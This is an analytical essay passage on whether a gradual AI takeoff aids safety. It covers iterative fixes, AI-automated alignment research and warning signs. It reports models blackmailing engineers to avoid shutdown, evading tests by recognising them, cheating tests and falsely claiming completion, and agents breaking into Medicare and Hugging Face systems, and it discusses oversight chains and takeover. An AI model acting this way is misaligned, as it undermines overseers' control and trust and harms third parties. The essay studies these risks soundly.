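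Anthropic has tested several generations of its Claude models for blackmail. In simulated scenarios, models acting as agents blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this evaluation.

Anthropic first had to find the cause. It considered whether later training had rewarded the behaviour, but concluded that the main factor was a tendency the model had acquired earlier and safety training had failed to remove. Blockport's *Anthropic: Claude stopped blackmailing engineers after retraining* reports experiments on smaller models in which training on scenarios that mirrored the evaluation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the example refusals to explain why the behaviour was wrong, the rate fell to about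 3%. As in Chen and colleagues' experiment, a fix aimed narrowly at the test did less than a broader one.

The meaning of the perfect scores is less clear. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to report full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The company explained, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, that the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the tests, and that it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. A model may behave well in a test because it detects the test. If more capable models are better at this, retesting will become less reliable as the point of no return approaches, however slow the takeoff is.

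After Anthropic fixed, or at least suppressed, the failure it had been measuring, it found other worrying behaviours by running models through a wider range of simulated deployments. Trial and error should work this way, provided that developers keep looking for failures and can survive the ones they find.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers will eventually have to get a dangerous system right without having tried one before, which he calls the "first critical try". He thought people could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but a sufficiently bad failure leaves nobody to retry. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

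Christiano accepted that the first critical try has to succeed, but he objected to any suggestion that people can't learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The researcher Sam Marks pointed out that AI systems may begin to deceive before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to iterate. He expects informative failures to start early, which makes *D* larger in the formula. Carlsmith added that developers might learn from catching AI systems that attempt to take over. He also noted that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

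Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), replies that earlier experiments may not teach enough, though he says he never denied their value. He cites NASA's Mars Observer, an $813 million probe launched in 1992. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers and knew the relevant physics. NASA lost contact three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions.

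A means of correction can also fail. NASA built its Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could fix problems after it landed on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more corrections.

Yudkowsky uses the German invasion of France in 1940 to argue that continuity doesn't guarantee time to learn. The battalions crossed the border continuously, one after another, but France couldn't study the first and rebuild its fortifications before the next arrived. In the formula, *T* was much smaller than *c*.

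His best argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Developers can experiment safely only on systems that are unable to kill them, and a system that reasons well will know whether it can. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, even if their character never changes. Similarly, a gradual takeoff wouldn't prevent an AI system from changing its behaviour abruptly once it is able to win, because this could happen even if its capabilities improved smoothly.

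Marks's point is a partial answer, since a weaker system might misjudge its chances, act too early and fail. But a developer can't count on that, because a system cautious enough to wait would leave no such failure to learn from.

Both sides accept that a first critical try is likely and that earlier experiments teach something. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put it, they disagree about how much of what developers learn will transfer. The historical examples can't settle that, because Mars Observer was picked to show that preparation can fall short and the moon landing to show that it can be enough. The experiments on fixes are more relevant, but none of them involved a system that could have seized power.

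### Problems that trial and error does not reveal

Wentworth's objection applies even if developers have plenty of attempts. Trial and error fixes the problems that people notice, and he thinks the hard part of alignment consists of problems they miss. In 2022 he illustrated this with a portable air conditioner. Its single hose blew hot air out of the window, which drew warm outside air into the rest of the house. Buyers felt the cool air in front of the machine and gave it five stars. He argued that they would not notice the problem even if they had a few more years.

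Christiano disputed the example. He first estimated the loss of efficiency at 25–30%, and he and Wentworth later settled on roughly 40% as the best estimate on paper. Specialists knew about the flaw, however, and the US Department of Energy's official ratings took it into account. Wentworth replied that the ratings gave 80% of the weight to conditions in which the air outside was only 1.6°C warmer than the air inside, when the flaw matters least. The machine sold well even though experts knew about the flaw. For AI, this suggests two different obstacles: developers might fail to notice a flaw, or they might know about it and have little incentive to fix it.

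Correction can also make a problem harder to see. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the programs fail silently. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. Such training removes some real faults but selects for others that the judge tends to overlook.

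Some failures never appear in testing because nobody asks the right question. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone gets an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works as promised and publishes the plans. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power would not have revealed that danger.

Wentworth concluded that he didn't much care about takeoff speeds, because the technical problems are similar whether takeoff is fast or gradual. If he is right, iterative alignment fails in gradual takeoffs too, so it is no reason to hope for one.

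He set out the reasoning in a toy model. Suppose a group of people is able to find 80% of the problems in a system, given enough time, and will never find the other 20% because it doesn't know what to ask. It finds half of the findable problems in the first week, another quarter in the next two weeks, another eighth in the next four, and so on. A formula that fits these numbers is

*F(t) = 0.8 × t / (t + 1)*

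where *F* is the share of all problems found after *t* weeks. The group has found 40% after one week and just over 79% after two and a half years. Extending the takeoff from 60 days to 480, as in the earlier example, raises the share only from 72% to 79%.

Tom Davidson, whose forecast of a fast but continuous takeoff appeared earlier, replied in the comments. He said his argument needed only some chance that the problems people can't find aren't fatal. If so, extra time may help people find the last fatal problem. He argued that extra time is worth having because nobody can be sure how hard alignment is.

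The toy model supports him more than the small rise from 72% to 79% suggests, because safety requires finding every fatal problem. The table shows the chance of finding them all if each fatal problem is a random draw from Wentworth's mixture.

| Number of fatal problems | Chance of finding all in 60 days | In 480 days | With unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 37% | 49% | 51% |
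| 10 | 4% | 9% | 11% |

With ten fatal problems, the longer takeoff more than doubles the chance of success, but only to 9%. The last column shows the limit on that chance, however long the takeoff lasts. Wentworth thinks the real limit is close to zero, and told Davidson it would be "one hell of a miracle" if trial and error could find every fatal problem. He believes people mostly fix the problems they can easily see, so those that remain fatal will tend to be hidden. If each of the ten problems had a 50% chance of being unfindable, instead of 20%, the limit would drop to about 0.1%.

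Wentworth does think time is valuable for other kinds of work. He hopes that mathematical tools for understanding what happens inside AI systems could expose problems that watching their behaviour would never reveal. Such tools would let researchers find more problems and so raise the limit. But he doubts that developing them requires access to nearly superhuman AI, so years before the takeoff might be as useful for this work as a slow takeoff.

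*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) replies directly to Wentworth's essay. It describes a scenario in which extremely careful developers have an AI system of roughly human level that mostly accepts correction and shutdown, and they monitor its reasoning. It considers whether they could gradually make the system fully accept correction, and calls the attempt reckless and likely, but not certain, to fail.

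The essay sorts Wentworth's obstacles into three groups and gives each a rough chance of causing disaster: 25% for sudden rises in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what to aim for and how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. One objection in the comments is that training rewards a system for appearing to accept correction but puts no direct pressure on how it thinks, so developers' tests may not measure what the developers think they do. On that view, the 50% and 70% estimates are too low.

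The author offers these numbers as thinking out loud, but they give a sense of how much a gradual takeoff might help. Ruling out sudden rises in capability would raise the chance of success from 11% to 15%. Eliminating deception and hidden problems would raise it to about 23%, and knowing exactly what to aim for would raise it to about 38%.

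## Using AI to speed up safety research

The second route to safety is for AI systems to do much of the research on keeping later systems safe. It depends on a range of ability in which a system is good enough to advance that research but couldn't yet overpower people if it tried. Help from a less capable system would make little difference, and people could rely on a more capable one only if they had already made it safe, which is the problem they wanted help with.

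*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how developers might use this range, adapting proposals by Joe Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike. The process starts with Agent 0, a system that people have confirmed is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Agent 0 and human researchers work out how to align Agent 1 and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which joins the team working on Agent 2. AI does a growing share of the work, and people hand over the main responsibility once AI outperforms them at every relevant task. The hope is that each system is only a little more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it.

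The final handover probably lies outside the range where AI is too weak to take over, because a system that could do all the safety research unsupervised could probably also seize control if it tried. Developers would have to trust the system based on the earlier stages. The optimistic scenario therefore also depends on the system deserving that trust, which takeoff speed doesn't determine.

A sudden jump in capability breaks the chain in which each AI system helps check the next. Suppose Agent 3 can do a junior researcher's work, and Agent 4, built with slightly more computing power, is far beyond any human expert. Agent 3 must then look for faults in a system it can barely follow, because the intermediate systems that might have managed it never exist. If capability jumps over the whole range in which AI is both a useful helper and controllable, developers never get such a helper, even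 if decades pass before and after the jump. A smaller jump that lands inside that range skips only part of it.

Faster progress shortens the time AI systems spend in the range where they are both useful and controllable, but they still pass through all of it. Suppose the range covers three doublings of capability. If each doubling takes 120 days, developers have useful and controllable helpers for 360 days. If progress is ten times faster, they have the same succession of helpers for 36 days.

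### Whether the useful range exists

In his exchange with Davidson, Wentworth argued that AI will be able to speed up the hard parts of alignment research only when it is too late. He reasoned that people do most of the work on any task until AI becomes at least as good at it as they are, and then AI does most of it. He expects explosive self-improvement to begin roughly when AI reaches that point in AI research. Since alignment research is technically similar to other AI research, AI should reach that point in both at about the same time. Explosive self-improvement would then begin about when AI became able to do most alignment research, however gradual progress had been until then.

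His argument depends on the disputed assumption that AI research speeds itself up explosively once AI does most of it. But four of the replies in the thread don't challenge it.

AI may automate half of both safety and capabilities research before the intelligence explosion begins. This would help with alignment, but it would also bring the explosion forward. On the simplest assumptions, these effects cancel out. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research, people do twice as much safety work per month but have half as many months to do it. Partial automation increases the total amount of safety work done before the explosion only if something favours safety research, or if capability also depends on things that faster research doesn't speed up, such as building new chip factories.

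Another reply is that the leading developer might choose to use its AI systems for alignment instead of self-improvement. If the systems make safety research four times as fast and the developer keeps capability research at its old pace, people get four times as much safety work done before the next level of capability. This would be possible even if Wentworth is right about the timing, because a developer that could start an explosion could choose not to. But the developer would need a large enough lead, or rivals who make the same choice.

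AI might become useful for alignment first if it is better suited to alignment than to capability research, but Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Capability researchers can train a model, measure its performance, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't deploy a potentially dangerous system to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to study substitutes, such as weaker models or tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about the real system. If AI learns tasks with a clear measure of success more easily, it may speed up capability research first, which would be worse than the simultaneous transition Wentworth expects.

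The last reply is that explosive self-improvement may need more computing power than some kinds of alignment work. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues on transferring fixes between models, each attempted fix required training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics chip, and running an AI researcher cost roughly $4 an hour. A shortage of chips could hold back self-improvement for some time without affecting research on this scale.

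The replies about allocation and computing power are the most persuasive, because both could hold even if AI became equally good at the two kinds of research at the same time. But experiments on small models, which need little computing power, may not address the hard parts of alignment that Wentworth has in mind.

### Whether AI labour can make up for lost time

Even if the range exists, a fast takeoff might cross it before anyone gets much done. But in Google DeepMind's plan, which sets no limit on how fast capability rises in calendar time, Shah and colleagues expect AI to do much of the safety planning and monitoring. A surge in capability would then be less abrupt relative to the labour spent preparing for it. If capability rises ten times as fast and safety researchers get ten times as much done each month, every step up in capability receives as much preparation as before. This route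 would then need capability to rise continuously, but the rise wouldn't have to be slow.

In the podcast interview, Filan and Albanie discussed how this might work. At any time, developers would have safeguards they expected to hold for, say, the next doubling of research input, and they would start work on the next set well before that doubling was complete. Albanie said DeepMind currently spreads its effort over several approaches but would concentrate on automated safety research if progress accelerated sharply.

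How far AI labour can make up for lost time depends on how much of the safety work it speeds up. Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law for problems of this kind:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)*

Here *a* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long the work takes people, and *s* is how many times as fast AI makes that share. If AI makes 80% of safety research 20 times as fast, the research as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.04), or about 4.2, times as fast. The remaining 20% then takes up five-sixths of the total time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up would be only fivefold.

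Now suppose AI crosses the useful range ten times faster. Researchers work 4.2 times as fast for a tenth of the time, so they do about 42% as much safety work as unaided people would have done at the original pace. In the earlier example, they do about 150 days' worth of ordinary research in 36 days, compared with the 360 days unaided people would have had at the original pace.

AI help would also be available in a slow takeoff, which makes the comparison even worse for the fast one. With the same speed-up, 360 days would yield 1,500 days' worth of research, ten times as much as in the fast takeoff. So AI labour may keep preparation in a fast takeoff close to what unaided people could have achieved in a slow one, but it doesn't make the two takeoffs equally safe.

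| Share of safety work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share becomes 20 times as fast | Safety work done in a tenfold faster crossing, relative to unaided people at the original pace | The same, if AI's share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 19% | 20% |
| 80% | 4.2 times | 42% | 50% |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 69% | 100% |
| 95% | 10.3 times | 103% | 200% |

For safety research to keep up with a tenfold acceleration in capability research, AI has to speed up about 95% of it. That is demanding, but if AI is the reason that capability research has become ten times as fast, and *s* is again 20, then AI must be speeding up about 95% of that research too. DeepMind's counterargument therefore works if safety research is as easy to automate as capability research. Wentworth's premise that the two are technically similar would support DeepMind's counterargument,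 though he uses it to argue that AI help will come too late.

### What automated researchers have done

Two studies from 2026 show which parts of research AI can already do. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, but one gave it a score to improve and the other an open question.

Chen and colleagues had five AI agents work in parallel on each of their ten alignment failures for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to retrain the model, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model or training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model and shared its score and code with the other four. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect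 one, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to devise methods for the same tests, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers were paid $150 an hour, while the agents cost $4 an hour.

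Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best of many attempts favours lucky scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the safety score without damaging the model's general abilities. Some of those ideas might have worked after a few rounds of adjustment.

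More surprisingly, the agents did about as well without a human idea to start from. Chen and colleagues compared 30 new runs that began with a human idea to 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point, and found no clear difference. At least for failures that already have good tests, AI may not need an experienced researcher to choose the direction of the research.

Chen and colleagues also tried something close to one step in the chain from Agent 0 to Agent 1. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version was slightly more capable, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and brought the early version to 65% on a set of simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released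 after its full alignment training.

This result is encouraging for a continuous takeoff, in which each system only has to align one slightly more capable than itself. But the early version had already received some training related to alignment, and the score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. The experiment also can't show how well the method would work across a large jump in capability.

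In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could answer a research question without a score to optimize. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other asked how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

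Both papers failed, with the personas paper scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including literature reviews, repairs to crashing machines and hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and inconclusive tests. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

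The agents also made poor use of criticism. They could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess their drafts, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. In response, they added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to change the research itself. One human reviewer objected that an agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators for predictions. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, so even people who study AI closely underestimated the agents' engineering ability.

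Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They had also spent months on their own answers, which may have made them less open to different ones. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

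The studies suggest that *a* is already high for fixing failures that people know how to measure, but much lower for choosing what to investigate and judging whether the evidence answers the question. Anthropic reports another success from earlier in 2026, in which agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this task had an automatic score too.

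Capability research also involves judgment, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If developers can make most of their progress by improving measurable scores, AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. DeepMind's counterargument would then lack the condition it depends on, even in a perfectly continuous takeoff.

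### The parts that resist speeding up

Some experiments take a long time no matter how quickly AI plans them. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

Their search shows how large the difference could be. Five agents tried about 150 methods, or 30 each, within two days. If each trial had taken three days, the five agents would have needed 90 days. The 360-day range from the earlier example has room for four such searches, while the 36-day range is too short for one.

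Developers with enough chips could run all 150 trials at once and finish in three days, but then no agent could learn from another's result before choosing its own method. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results on one failure, the share of the safety gap the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

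Review is another bottleneck. Suppose a safety project takes people 100 days, including ten days of review. If AI does the other 90 days' work 20 times as fast, the project takes 14.5 days. Review takes up more than two-thirds of that, so the obvious way to save more time is to review less carefully.

Bowkis and colleagues think that AI-generated safety research will need more careful review than human work. Like Wentworth, they expect training on human approval to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Eventually, an AI system might offer a solution that rests on an argument no human can follow.

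Checking matters because AI models already make errors that people catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in only 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and two-thirds of those cases involved resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. But they note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

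Reviewers also have to combine the results, which is harder than checking each one. Papers, like stacked safeguards, can all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues point out that ten papers that rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI systems behave may provide little more evidence than one. AI makes this more likely, since copies of one model share the same training and may overlook the same problems.

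AI could take over some of the checking. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the AI reviewer found many of the faults that human experts later considered most serious, though it listed them among numerous minor complaints. It isn't clear how well the reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. Researchers could also break a difficult judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues consider this promising, but they think some of the smaller judgments will still be difficult and that nobody yet has a good method for recombining them when their errors are related.

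Finally, someone has to decide what to do with the results. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety, and that people will have to make decisions in periods that are short by human standards. A company that needs two weeks to weigh the evidence and approve a new system can easily do so if capability doubles every 120 days. If it doubles every 12 days, the next system is ready before the company has decided about the last one. The company could let AI decide, but that would require the trust that the review was supposed to establish.

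Albanie told Filan it is highly plausible that the lack of a strong enough case for safety will hold back progress. DeepMind's plan would then require a halt, which would give researchers more calendar time. So where safety checks can't keep up, using AI to speed up safety research does depend on slower progress.

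## Warning signs and the time needed to act on them

The third route to safety depends on AI systems failing in visible, survivable ways early enough for people to prevent worse failures. In the interviews Bergal reported, Shah and Christiano both said they might change their views after seeing how institutions dealt with safety problems.

They had few cases to draw on in 2019. By late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's cases are the best documented, and their dates show how long a company and several governments took to respond.

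### The stages of a response

A warning has to get through five stages to be of any use. A survivable failure occurs, someone detects it, the people who can act on it find out, they decide what to do, and their decision takes effect. The last four stages take time, so the route works only if

*detection + disclosure + decision + effect < D × T*

The left side adds up the days each stage takes. *T* is still the length of one capability doubling, but *D* is now the number of doublings between the first warning and the point of no return.

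A company can correct its own system without telling anyone, but disclosure matters when someone else has to act, such as the victim of a break-in, a regulator, or a rival whose models may have the same fault.

A jump past the point of no return removes the first stage, so the later stages cannot begin. If every existing system is too weak to do much harm and the next is too strong to stop, nobody sees a survivable failure, even if people have had decades to prepare. A jump can also interrupt a response that is under way. A company might detect a failure on Monday and schedule a pause for Friday, but finish a model on Wednesday that is past the point of no return.

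A takeoff that is fast in calendar time still includes all five stages, but may not leave enough time to complete them. Software can detect some failures within minutes, so detection could keep up with even a very fast takeoff. The stages most likely to take too long are those in which people have to agree, for example on whether to stop a valuable training run or what a new law should require.

### Two failures in the summer of 2026

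The first case involves Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on November 23. Early on June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

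OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

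Services Australia therefore heard about the breach 83 days after it happened. (Some accounts imply 84 because they combine the American date of the breach, June 18, with the Australian date of the email.) OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover and record the breach, and at least another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email. During those 29 days, only OpenAI knew about the problem, and it could not take the portal offline.

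The second case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had noticed related misbehaviour in late May, with agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to.

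OpenAI had two more chances to react. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI began repairs. The leaders handling that response didn't know about the messages between agents or understand their importance, although another team had seen some of the messages weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, cybersecurity tests restarted on July 7, four days before the attack.

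So detection isn't complete when one employee sees a problem. The information also has to reach someone with the authority to act on it.

The delay may also have made the later failure worse. The model mainly responsible for the attack was being trained while agents were communicating and going online without permission. OpenAI found that this training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. A developer that misses a warning may therefore reinforce the same fault in its next model.

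The table puts both cases and their aftermath in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and going online without permission | Partial detection |
| June 19 | An agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Failure |
| June 27 | An alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue | Detection, and a decision not to stop |
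| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | Failure |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Disclosure by the victim |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, informs Hugging Face and begins containment | Detection, disclosure and first response |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | Public disclosure |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible | Decision takes effect |
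| By August 12 | OpenAI records the Medicare breach | Detection |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run | Public disclosure of a pause |
| August 28 | OpenAI restarts work on the largest run | End of the hold |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Disclosure to the victim |
| September 15 | Services Australia takes the portal offline | Decision takes effect |
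| September 20 | A research model gains limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training again | New failure and response |
| October 1 | OpenAI resumes training its most capable models | End of the second pause |

### How the delays compare with the pace of AI

METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, or 120 days. The next table shows how many doublings would occur during each delay at that pace and at a pace ten times faster.

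| Interval | Days | Doublings, at 120 days each | Doublings, at 12 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's first containment | 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| September incident to the restart of training | 11 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Late-May observation to the July containment | About 55 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to California's lawsuit | 128 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
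| Illinois' audit law to the first audits | About 540 | 4.5 | 45 |

At the current pace, each of OpenAI's delays took less than one doubling. If the first warning comes three doublings before the point of no return, people have 360 days to act, and even the slow Medicare notification, which took 83 days, would use less than a quarter of them. At ten times the pace, they have 36 days. OpenAI could still contain an attack like the one on Hugging Face in that time, but an 83-day silence would last more than twice as long.

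These comparisons are rough because a time horizon doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Nobody knows how many doublings separate the failures of 2026 from the point of no return. If it is less than one doubling, some of OpenAI's delays were already too long.

Laws take even longer. Illinois enacted its AI audit law in July 2026, but the audits don't start until 2028. At the current pace, the time horizon would double four or five times in between, growing by a factor of about 23. Australia's government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents and may introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. Even if that law took effect on January 1, 2027, the time horizon would have doubled more than one and a half times since the Medicare breach.

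Governments can move sooner when a suitable law already exists. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16 under existing law on public nuisance and unfair competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In the complaint, he describes the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of putting growth ahead of safety. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Even with the law in place, he didn't file until 128 days after the attack began, and a lawsuit doesn't itself change how a company trains its models.

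Companies can also decide in advance what they will do. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development when it can't adequately safeguard a system, and it described its summer pause as acting on that commitment. Such a commitment shortens the decision stage because staff only need to establish whether the agreed condition holds. They still have to recognise that it does, and on June 27 the people on call saw no need to stop.

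### Why warnings might fail even in a gradual takeoff

More time doesn't help if people see a warning but don't treat it as one. Yudkowsky made a related argument in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He cited an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it.

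Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm makes everyone aware that everyone else knows there might be a fire, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent for AGI. He thought experts would keep disagreeing about how close it was, and anyone who reacted strongly would look foolish until very late.

The Hugging Face attack came closer to a fire alarm than most events, but people can agree that a failure happened and still draw very different conclusions about how much needs to change. On August 26 OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, but in a technical report published the same day it attributed the misbehaviour to a rare and unexpected combination of events. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the attack and its effects inside OpenAI as a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times'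 *‘Significant loss of control’*. Staff at Services Australia initially marked the Medicare breach as low in impact, but the government later set up a taskforce to investigate it.

But Yudkowsky's essay is about recognising that AGI is near, and people can stop a particular training run without agreeing on that. OpenAI paused training even though it considered the circumstances unusual. The fire-alarm argument is therefore more convincing when applied to measures that need wide agreement, such as laws or proposals to slow the whole field, than to a company's response to its own failure.

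Another danger is that people get used to small failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue compiled before the July attack, includes 24 incidents from public sources, most of which METR believes happened in real use. METR had also found more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing its long-running model and publishing what had gone wrong, but he also wrote, "We have become numb to all this." In his view, people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when the fault interferes with a planned release.

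Habituation might explain the decision on June 27, since the staff on call could have regarded odd behaviour as normal in a hacking test. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons, so this is only a guess. If habituation is a serious problem, a gradual takeoff could make it worse, because each failure would be only slightly more alarming than the last and people would have longer to get used to them.

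But repeated failures also give people practice. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform those affected even when it has only partial information. A company that has stopped a training run once also knows better how to do it again. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether someone has to fix the cause of each failure or can record it and carry on.

If a model recognises tests, people may never see a warning. Anthropic held back full results for some of Claude Haiku 4.5's tests for this reason. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it believes a situation is real, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in 500 runs drops from over 99% to 39%. Testers could make up for that with ten times as many runs, but no number of runs would reveal the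 problem if the model recognised every test.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, but this didn't stop them. OpenAI found that they often reasoned about how the test's grading program would score them. Many continued the attack after they had the correct answer because they wrongly believed the program would require more.

A model that recognises a test therefore hides misbehaviour it expects testers to object to, including any attempt to gain power later, but not misbehaviour it considers a way of passing. The failures of 2026 were easy to see partly because the agents were trying to get a high score, so they are weak evidence that a model with a reason to hide its intentions would show similar warning signs.

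### What the warnings achieved

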